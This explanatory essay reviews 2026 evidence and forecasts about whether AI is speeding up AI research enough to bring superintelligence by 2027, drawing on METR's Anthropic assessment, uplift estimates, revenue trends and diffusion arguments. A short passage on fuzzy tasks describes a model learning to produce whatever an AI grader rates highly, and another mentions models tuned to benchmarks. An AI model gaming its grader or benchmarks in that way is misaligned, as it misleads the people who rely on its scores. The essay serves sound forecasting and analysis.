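METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so their scores may be the misleading ones. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already score near the top. All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track ability in the wider world.

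Unreleased models also affect the estimate, which rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when they are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but that this explanation doesn't fit once unreleased models are added. Outsiders can't test those models, so they can't check the data points that matter most here.

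METR tentatively guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suspects that Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

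Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. The published benchmark data support the claim that progress accelerated, but METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are almost entirely redacted.

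There are good reasons to give METR's word some weight. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) and Bot Mutiny report that METR lives on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. However, METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

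Anthropic's private numbers support the same conclusion. In a report published in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. An unpublished version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in that document.

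The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

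### The feedback loop

Faster progress today does not guarantee faster progress tomorrow. Recursive self-improvement can fade if each improvement is harder to find than the one before. A simple equation shows what decides the outcome:

```
S = L^0.55 × C^0.45 ÷ D
```

S is the speed of software progress, meaning better algorithms and training methods. L is research labour, including the work AI does. C is the computing power available for experiments. D is difficulty, or how much more effort the next improvement takes. Each starts at 1. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, takes the exponents on L and C from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Dividing by D accounts for diminishing returns.

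Because the exponent on labour is 0.55, doubling labour makes research only 1.46 times as fast. Researchers who can write code instantly still have to wait for their experiments. Doubling research speed through labour alone requires about 3.5 times as much labour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every time software becomes twice as good, the next improvement becomes 1.4 times as hard to find. If the better software also doubles research labour, the speed of progress is multiplied by 1.46 ÷ 1.4, a gain of about 4%. Each round then goes slightly faster than the last, and progress keeps accelerating without any extra chips. If the better software raises labour by only half, speed is multiplied by 1.25 ÷ 1.4, a loss of about 11%, and each round goes slower than the last.

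More chips can keep a weak feedback loop going for a while. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year. If a round takes six months, compute grows 1.73 times during it, which multiplies speed by 1.28 and turns the 11% loss into a 14% gain. But compute doesn't grow faster when research speeds up. Once a round takes three months, compute grows only 1.32 times during it, and the gain falls to about 1%. Progress then stays fast but stops accelerating. So the same AI system could lead to an explosion or a plateau, depending on two quantities that nobody has measured well: how much each improvement adds to research labour, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

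Kwa estimated labour uplift from the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic model then gives an uplift equal to the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This estimate hardly changes if coding and other research work substitute for each other more or less easily than the model assumes.

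It depends much more on whether the new code is worth as much as the old. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and people generate code they would not have bothered to write by hand. After adjusting for such effects, Kwa's central estimate in July was about 2.5, which the equation converts into research about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

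Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's assessment and estimates a much larger uplift. A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and software. If the two used to contribute equally to progress and only software has sped up, software must now be improving three times as fast for overall progress to have doubled in speed. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it must be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

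Cotra then estimates the labour uplift needed to produce this software speed-up. Cotra treats labour and experimental compute as equally important, so the uplift has to be the square of the speed-up, or four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing just to hold the new pace, which brings Cotra's estimate to roughly ten. A tenfold uplift is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day, which would help much more than giving each researcher nine new colleagues.

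Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar uplift of about 12 times from internal models, up from a median of four in March. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Unlike Anthropic's staff, those programmers had little experience with AI tools, but the experiment is still a reason not to treat 12 as independent confirmation of ten. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

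### From METR's estimate to 2027

The AI Futures Project used METR's numbers to produce its November forecast. Lifland and colleagues first separated out the part of the acceleration that comes from AI, and got a speed-up of 1.7 times. That is roughly the result if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a speed-up of 1.72 times.

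The result depends heavily on METR's choice of data. If the same calculation uses the 1.4 figure for all developers, the AI-driven speed-up is only about 1.3. That would have surprised few people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when there would be a SAR, an AI researcher good enough that a company could do without human ones.

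| Method | Date for a SAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate, though growth could also be faster than exponential |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up from automation |
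| Extend the growing effect that each point on Epoch's index has on research speed | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much automation there was a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that software can keep accelerating without more chips |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 | Relies on simulations the model considered very unlikely |

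Research taste is the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. The last date moves later if the simulations must also show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because the growth since then looks less steep. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

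None of these dates is later than 2028, and several of the methods leave out something that would make a SAR arrive sooner. Both points support the forecast, but the six estimates are not independent. They rely mostly on measurements from one company over about a year, and several start from METR's estimate of the acceleration. If that estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early.

The project's August model gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, so anyone who fully trusted the model should have doubted METR's measurement. Even if a measurement this high were five times as likely with a real speed-up as without one, it would raise the probability from 4% to only about 17%. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had been wrong. They have some possible explanations but describe the analysis as highly preliminary.

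This also affects how much to trust the February 2027 date, which comes only from the simulations that agreed with METR, a small and extreme minority. In the typical one, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's staff finding none of the AI-designed evaluations useful two months later. The two could both be true, because Anthropic's researchers have stronger models than the public ones METR tested, and because designing evaluations is only one kind of research. If the public models released in 2027 still can't design an evaluation that METR wants to use, the simulations behind the earliest dates will look much less plausible.

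## Is AI speeding up its own development enough to bring superintelligence soon?

Forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 assume that AI is already making AI research much faster, and that AI will soon master everything else once it takes over that research. Karthik Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) disputes both assumptions. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. By 22 November, Tadepalli was uncomfortable with that position and thought people were changing their forecasts too quickly.

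### Extra computing power as a rival explanation

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute. Experimental compute has an exponent of 0.45 in the feedback-loop equation, so if Anthropic had twice as much of it as the old trend predicted, software progress would be 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. If software accounts for two-thirds of overall progress and training compute for the rest, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, which matches Tadepalli's figure. That would be about a quarter of the increase METR measured, without any speedup from AI.

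In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks experimental compute has almost certainly grown faster than its old trend, because a sensible company gives researchers more chips if AI lets them write and launch experiments more quickly. Tadepalli calculates that if the company increases experimental compute in proportion to labour uplift, labour and compute contribute to the acceleration in the ratio of their exponents, 55 to 45. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Under this split, 44% of the acceleration comes from AI's labour and 36% from the extra chips.

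The weakest assumption is that Anthropic could get the extra chips at a constant price. It would have to buy them in a tight market or divert them from training and paying customers, and both get more expensive the more chips it needs. But the price would have to rise steeply to support METR's number. For AI's labour to get 80% of the combined credit for labour and compute, each doubling of experimental compute would have to make the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive.

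METR's defenders have a better reply: the 80% may be right as a causal claim. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them worth buying, the acceleration wouldn't have happened without AI. The two sides could then agree on what caused the past acceleration and still disagree about whether it will continue. A company that moves its experiments from 30% of its chips to 60% doubles its experimental compute, but it can't do so again the same way. After that, experimental compute can grow only as fast as the company's total supply. An acceleration that owes much to reallocated chips should therefore slow on its own, while one that comes from better AI researchers could reinforce itself.

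Outsiders may be able to check this in 2027. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power and how much of their research AI performs, and gives a first snapshot for Anthropic. With a year of such figures, outsiders could see whether capabilities keep accelerating once the share of chips going to research levels off. If they do, that would count strongly against Tadepalli's explanation. One snapshot can't show this, and the figures would be much more useful if Anthropic also released the numbers for 2024 and 2025.

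### What a sevenfold uplift would imply

Labour uplift is easy to misunderstand because researchers can mean several things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift precisely: a company would be equally happy keeping its AI assistance or losing all of it and having every technical employee work four times as fast, at everything from coding to meetings. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was providing that much uplift.

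In the earlier explainer, Tadepalli used a sevenfold uplift to account for most of the acceleration. In the later post, he considers what else would be true if that number were right. Adding researchers helps less than speeding up the existing ones, because extra people have to coordinate and can't all work on the bottleneck. If speeding everyone up by some factor is worth as much as multiplying the staff by that factor squared, a sevenfold uplift is worth 49 times as many researchers. Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier AI. By the same equation, it would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than its frontier AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

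OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a survey of what its researchers would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. The loss of compute is equivalent to an uplift of about 1.34 and the loss of headcount to about 1.29, and it is reassuring that the two nearly agree. If experimental compute stays the same, uplifts of this size make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

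The table applies the same equation to several estimates of labour uplift. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that ideas tend to get harder to find, so the speeds in the last two columns are too high, especially for the larger uplifts.

| Labour uplift | Origin of the estimate | Equivalent loss of researchers | Equivalent loss of experimental compute | Overall progress, same compute | Overall progress, compute raised in proportion |
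|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | OpenAI survey | 41% | 27% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate, July | 84% | 67% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 7 | Tadepalli's earlier explainer | 98% | 91% | 2.3 times | 5.0 times |
| 12 | Anthropic staff polls, October | 99% | 95% | 2.9 times | 8.3 times |

The 1.3 in the first row probably underestimates AI's total contribution. OpenAI's question compared current AI with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, rather than with no AI. The 1.3 therefore measures only what the models of the following eleven months added, and the total is 1.3 multiplied by whatever GPT-5.2 already provided.

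A METR (2026) survey allows a rough estimate of the missing factor. Between February and April, when models of about that generation were in common use, 349 technical workers reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Multiplying that by 1.3 gives a total uplift of 1.8 to 2.6, which would make overall progress about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast with no extra compute. The product is only a guide, because the survey asked different people a different question. It may also overcorrect, because METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with a period that ended in October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. The right starting point is therefore somewhere between GPT-5.2 and no AI at all. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than the survey implies, but not by much.

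Even the corrected figure is far from seven. For seven to be right, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to make researchers more than five times as fast, and hardly anyone was saying that in December 2025. But a modest uplift is compatible with the acceleration METR measured. If experimental compute grew in proportion, an uplift of 1.8 to 2.6 would make overall progress roughly 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast, a range that includes METR's main estimate of 1.9. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 fits too. So METR may be right about the pace of progress while Anthropic's staff are wrong about its cause.

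Cotra reaches a much higher uplift, about ten, by assuming that compute stayed on its old trend and that ideas have become harder to find. That is a coherent reply to Tadepalli, but it is awkward for anyone expecting an explosion, because the larger the uplift behind a given acceleration, the faster the returns to research must be shrinking. With compute on trend, an uplift of 12 would make software progress 3.9 times as fast if ideas were no harder to find than usual. METR's figure is 1.9 times as fast, which would require an uplift of only about 2.4. If the uplift was 12, the rest must have gone into overcoming extra difficulty, which would have had to rise by a factor of about 1.7 beyond its normal growth in roughly a year.

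People's reactions to the 98% figure are also an uncertain guide. A company that had to dismiss nearly everyone would keep its best researchers, who may contribute far more than 2% of its good ideas, so the bargain is less absurd than it sounds. But after a year of building on AI-written code, losing AI would be much worse than never having had it, so people may now give up a lot to keep it even if it hasn't made them much faster. The obvious next step is for Anthropic to ask its own researchers OpenAI's question, with "no AI" as the alternative. If the median answer in 2027 is that they would give up 90% of their colleagues to keep AI, Tadepalli's argument from implausibility fails. Continued hiring wouldn't settle the matter, because AI that makes each researcher more productive can also make it more worthwhile to hire another.

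### Why self-reported gains mislead

Anthropic's figure of 12 came from informal Slack polls in which staff chose an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, with good reason, since its own experiment did the most to discredit this kind of self-report.

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. Randomizing meant that the tasks done with AI were on average no easier than the others, so comparing completion times showed AI's effect on speed. The programmers felt faster with AI but were actually slower. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies. Programmers may well still overestimate how much AI speeds them up, since that error comes from how people remember their work.

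Tadepalli gives a personal example of how it can arise. Reviewing METR's report took eight hours and would probably have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold speed-up. But this was a single burst of work unusually well suited to AI. Someone polled the next day is likely to remember the fivefold speed-up and forget the afternoon they spent in meetings. The format of the question can also push answers up. Tadepalli suspects that people who happily report being 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive, though the two are the same.

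People in METR's 2026 survey said AI made them about three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason for the gap is that AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher can now build an interactive dashboard in minutes that would once have taken days. This appears to save a lot of time, but without AI the researcher wouldn't have built the dashboard. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more careful in their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, or AI may have helped them less.

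Output figures don't rely on memory, but they have a similar weakness. Kwa inferred a more than twofold uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. A reader replied that their own team can now test more product ideas, and test them more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa's argument still has some force against the lowest estimates. If researchers spent half their time coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the other work isn't much of a bottleneck or that much of the new code isn't worth much.

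Companies often rely too heavily on staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had used a staff survey to argue that risk was low, but METR thought the survey was little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. So the flaws in these surveys aren't always a reason to expect longer timelines.

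Another randomised trial would be the best evidence. It is harder to run than in 2025, because people who depend on AI may refuse to work without it, or may leave out the tasks they would least want to do without it. A company could avoid this by giving every team the current model and giving randomly chosen teams the next one a month early. If the early teams completed several times as many successful experiments with the same chips, self-reports of large gains would be more credible. If they started several times as many experiments but only slightly more succeeded, the estimates near 1.3 would look right for each new model.

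### Google DeepMind's slower pace

If AI has become the main driver of progress, companies with the best internal AI should pull away from the rest. The research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. Tadepalli also once saw AI as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, and expected their stronger internal models to keep them ahead. Among the models publicly known in the spring of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was much weaker than Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By November, Google's newest models were competing with the best.

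Google credits AI with little of this recovery. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that humans remain involved even where AI has automated some components. According to the news site Decrypt's coverage of the report, AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt also reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

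A month later, one of the laboratory's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. He was using the term in its looser sense, of AI helping to build its successors, but the two statements are still hard to reconcile. AI could have become more important in the weeks between them, or it could have made up for something else that slowed down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. A laboratory can also praise its technology more freely in an interview than in a safety report, where a finding of rapid self-improvement can trigger new precautions. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers because it came with data, unlike the November remark.

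Google's return to the frontier is weaker evidence about Anthropic. Google has enormous computing resources, and a company that is catching up can copy approaches that others have shown to work. Google's success shows that a laboratory can reach the frontier without a large AI-driven speed-up, but Anthropic may still be getting one. Tadepalli concedes that Google's internal models are probably still behind. Before the autumn, they may have been too weak to speed up its AI development.

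This makes Google a useful test in 2027, because its public models are now much closer to its rivals'. If AI of this quality doubles the pace of research, Google's capability index should start rising faster within about a year. If a second safety report shows the index still rising at the same steady rate, that would suggest Anthropic's acceleration had a cause more specific to Anthropic, such as starting late on some training method or moving an unusually large share of its chips to research.

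### From AI research to everything else

TED-AI could arrive after December 2029 even if all of these doubts are wrong and a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives at the end of 2027, because the remaining step could take more than two years. The AI Futures Project expects that step to take far less time.

Tadepalli thinks the step from a SAR to TED-AI is the main point of disagreement between people with long and short timelines. The AI Futures Project's model treats this step as more AI research, so evidence that research is accelerating is also evidence that TED-AI is near. People with long timelines usually reject that connection because they think progress outside AI research will depend on things that researchers, however fast, can't produce by themselves. METR's assessment is about how quickly Anthropic's research is advancing, so somebody who expected AI to stall before it generalised has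 no reason to change their mind because of it. Tadepalli finds the objection plausible but admits to not having thought about it nearly enough to join the debate.

One possible obstacle is fuzzy tasks, whose results nobody can check quickly enough for reinforcement learning to work well. For example, it may take a decade to see how a company's strategy turned out, and even then it is hard to separate good strategy from luck. Developers can use another AI to grade the work instead, but the model then learns to produce whatever the grader rates highly, which reflects good judgement only to the extent that the grader has it.

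The best reply is that a SAR would already be good at fuzzy tasks. A company that no longer wants human researchers must trust its AI to decide which ideas are worth months of computing time, and no program can grade that decision when the AI makes it. This seems right, but a bad choice of experiment produces disappointing results within weeks, and a laboratory makes thousands of such choices a year. Few diplomats or judges get feedback that fast. Good judgement in AI research might therefore be one of the easier fuzzy skills to learn.

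Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level than on easily scored ones. The important question for 2027 is whether that gap grows. Specialists could blindly grade successive models' work in fields that developers haven't trained them on heavily, then compare the results with the models' ability in mathematics and code. If the hard-to-score work consistently reaches the standard that mathematics and code reached a year earlier, the obstacle is a delay of known length, and TED-AI could follow a SAR quite closely. If the delay gets longer with each model, something that faster AI research hasn't fixed is holding back progress on these tasks.

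Another obstacle is data that exists only outside AI research. An AI laboratory records nearly everything its researchers do, and it can create more data by running another experiment. By contrast, much of what a hospital manager or a trade negotiator knows was never written down, and other organisations own most of the rest. Some data won't exist until somebody tries something and waits for the result, as in a five-year clinical trial, which a SAR can't shorten by reasoning better.

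People become experts without reading everything in their field, so it must be possible to learn a profession from a few years of experience. A SAR might discover how to train models that learn as efficiently, and then the missing data would matter much less. Developers can also buy data. Lambert, an AI researcher, reports that some companies selling training environments now have revenue of more than $100 million or even $1 billion. He says researchers consider much of what they buy "frankly crap", yet the leading laboratories get a clear return from it. Better data should help even more, and Lambert thinks the quality is clearly fixable.

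The length of the delay would then depend heavily on how much data can be collected at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TED-AI needs fresh data from 200 professions and each takes six months to cover. A company would need five years if it could handle 20 at a time, but only six months if it could handle all 200 at once. In 2027, the most informative measurement would be how much expert data a model needs to reach professional standard in an unfamiliar field. A tenfold fall in that amount would largely answer the objection. If developers instead kept spending more on each new field to get the same improvement, TED-AI would not arrive until the data industry had collected the data it needs.

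The third difficulty is learning on the job. New employees often aren't much use for months, and become valuable by learning how their organisation works. Most AI models don't change between releases. They can write notes and read them later, but this is more like a new temp reading a very good handover document every morning than an employee learning the job over a year.

A SAR would also need some of the missing ability to learn on the job. Research projects last for months, and an AI that kept forgetting why an earlier experiment had failed could hardly replace the people running them. This problem is easier for an AI laboratory than for other employers, because the laboratory owns its records and can retrain a model on them as often as it likes. A hospital or bank may refuse to let anyone train on its data, and each would need a model that had learned different things. In 2027, an employer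 could test how well AI learns on the job by using the same model in one role for three months, without upgrading to a new release. If the model improves as much as a new hire does, this reason to expect a longer gap disappears.

Very powerful AI could arrive long before TED-AI, because these obstacles need not affect every task. TED-AI has to beat experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so slow progress in a few professions could delay it for years, even if AI was already far better than people at persuasion, hacking or chip design.

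### Better engineers, similar models

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts most of what insiders say about the speed of automation but rejects their conclusion. He thinks leading researchers expect AI to outperform them at their own jobs within a few years because they are watching it get dramatically better at engineering. He agrees that models will be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips in a few years. He argues that this will make experiments much easier to run but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature".

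Much of the engineering behind AI is well suited to automation because the results are easy to measure. An agent can try a change and see at once whether each chip processes more text per second, or whether an answer costs less to produce. Companies have already cut the cost of serving a model by 10–30% after announcing its price. Lambert expects agents to optimise the whole process until it runs close to the chips' physical limits. He thinks this will take only a few years, and that designing chips and models together will bring larger gains over a longer period.

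The limit on engineering gains is a reason to expect a burst of progress that later fades. If a company now gets 40% of the theoretical maximum out of its chips, perfect engineering can make them at most 2.5 times as productive. In the feedback-loop equation, that is like a one-time increase in compute. It would produce the kind of acceleration METR found at Anthropic, then stop contributing unless AI also got better at finding new ideas.

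Lambert's forecast is less sceptical than his title suggests. He thinks AI could automate pretraining research within two to three years of October 2026, at least for choosing designs and data for the current class of models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, so AI would be doing a good part of a SAR's job within the three-year window. He disagrees with the AI Futures Project mostly about what happens afterwards. He can imagine AI that makes many discoveries in biology and chemistry by connecting findings from fields whose specialists rarely talk, but has no economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

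The strongest objection to this is that enough cheap thinking may amount to a different kind of thinking. AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a completely new construction, which is hard to describe as efficient engineering. Lambert himself expects much near-term progress to come from letting models compute for longer on each problem, which becomes more affordable as costs fall. But in a field without a checker like the ones mathematicians use, someone has to read every answer, even if generating them is cheap.

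By the end of 2027, AI should have done most of the engineering involved in training some new models, which can then be compared with older ones at the same cost per task. If Lambert is right, the new models should match the older models' best work outside mathematics and coding for far less money, but seldom exceed it, however much anyone spends. If spending more makes them clearly better than the leading specialists at medical diagnosis or business strategy, he will have underestimated what automated engineering can do.

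## Why might capable AI still take many years to transform the world?

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so it could arrive years after the technology it depends on. For example, an AI that diagnosed illness better than any specialist would not change medicine until hospitals used it. Ege Erdil expects a long wait partly because he measures AI's progress by what people pay for it rather than by test scores. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect a long wait, because organisations and institutions change slowly however fast AI improves.

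### Erdil's revenue argument

No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, extrapolated revenue instead. He first estimated how much revenue full automation would bring. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. He scaled this up to the world, allowing for the smaller share of such jobs in most other countries, and got roughly $20 trillion.

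He then looked at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. At its growth rate in April 2025, Nvidia would have reached $20 trillion a year in revenue in seven or eight years. But growth that fast usually slows, so Erdil gave only about a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter since early 2023, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion.

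Erdil chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% every time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take about 26 years with this slowdown, compared with seven years at a constant growth rate.

He cites the internet as a precedent. Internet companies' combined revenue roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. It is still below $10 trillion today, which means it has doubled at most twice more in a quarter of a century, after adjusting for inflation.

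Erdil also expects AI workers to be expensive. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but he estimated that they are less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. He therefore thinks AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had less than a thousandth of the computing power of all human brains.

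Finally, he doubts that AI can get around these limits by improving its own software. He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that many software improvements only work, or can only be found, with more chips. He called these arguments "not very strong". He expects explosive growth eventually, when AI across the economy pays for more chips and factories, but that can't start until AI has automated much of it.

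### AI revenue in 2026

Nvidia's revenue partly reflects what investors hope AI will earn. AI developers' revenue from customers is closer to what AI is worth today, and it has grown much faster than the pace Erdil thought likely to last. Figures from Epoch AI and Todd imply that the leading developers' revenue doubled about every four months between the end of 2025 and July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached $100 billion a year.

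The table starts from the July figure and shows when revenue would reach the level corresponding to full automation of remote work. The second row assumes AI companies charge only a tenth of what the workers cost, since competition could easily push prices that low.

| Revenue at full automation | Growth continues | Growth rate falls 30% with each doubling | Growth slows tenfold at $800 billion, like the internet's |
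|---|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion a year | Early 2029 | 2037 | About 2042 |
| $2 trillion a year | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

Erdil's own threshold and slowdown now give 2037, close to his current median of 2040. But three of the six dates fall before December 2029, so revenue is no longer clear evidence for a long timeline. It supports one only if growth slows soon and AI companies capture most of the value of the work. The starting rate comes from seven months of an exceptional year, so there is good reason to expect some slowdown. By the end of 2027, the two companies would be earning about $1.9 trillion a year if growth continued at the starting rate, and less than half that under either slowdown.

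One of Erdil's supporting observations also looks weaker. In 2025 he calculated that AI earned only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, roughly the world's average income per person, and that this figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT appeared. If AI companies' computing power is tripling every year, as Kwa estimates, it less than doubled in the seven months when revenue more than tripled. Each chip would be earning about 70% more, though companies may also have moved chips from research to serving paying customers.

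People with short timelines also use revenue to make forecasts. In August, Lifland and colleagues used it in one of three methods for estimating when an automated coder would arrive, and were surprised that all three gave similar dates. An automated coder requires far less than full automation of remote work, so the same revenue trend can support very different forecasts.

### Institutions as the speed limit

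Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI's transformative effects would take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still be important.

They separate four steps. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into a useful product. Adoption is the decision to use the product. Diffusion is the longer process in which organisations, laws and habits change to make the most of it.

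Each step can be slow for its own reasons. A product may work in tests but be too unreliable to use. Hospital tools for predicting sepsis, for example, often fail in real use, according to the magazine Prospect. Diffusion can take even longer. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan compares it to the electrification of factories. Factory owners gained little by replacing a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

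In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of transformation, but they sound less sceptical about the technology than the 2025 essay, which rejected scenarios of sudden, very rapid progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it.

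Kapoor and colleagues also treat bottlenecks as things people can change. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years. In their view, most people stop there, when they should be asking whether simulations or different rules could make trials faster. If so, the length of the delay depends partly on how well institutions reform themselves.

### What the economic figures show

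So far, AI's effects have shrunk at each step from writing code to the wider economy. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A bottleneck can easily produce a gap like this. Suppose coding is 36% of the work of releasing software, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%.

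A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

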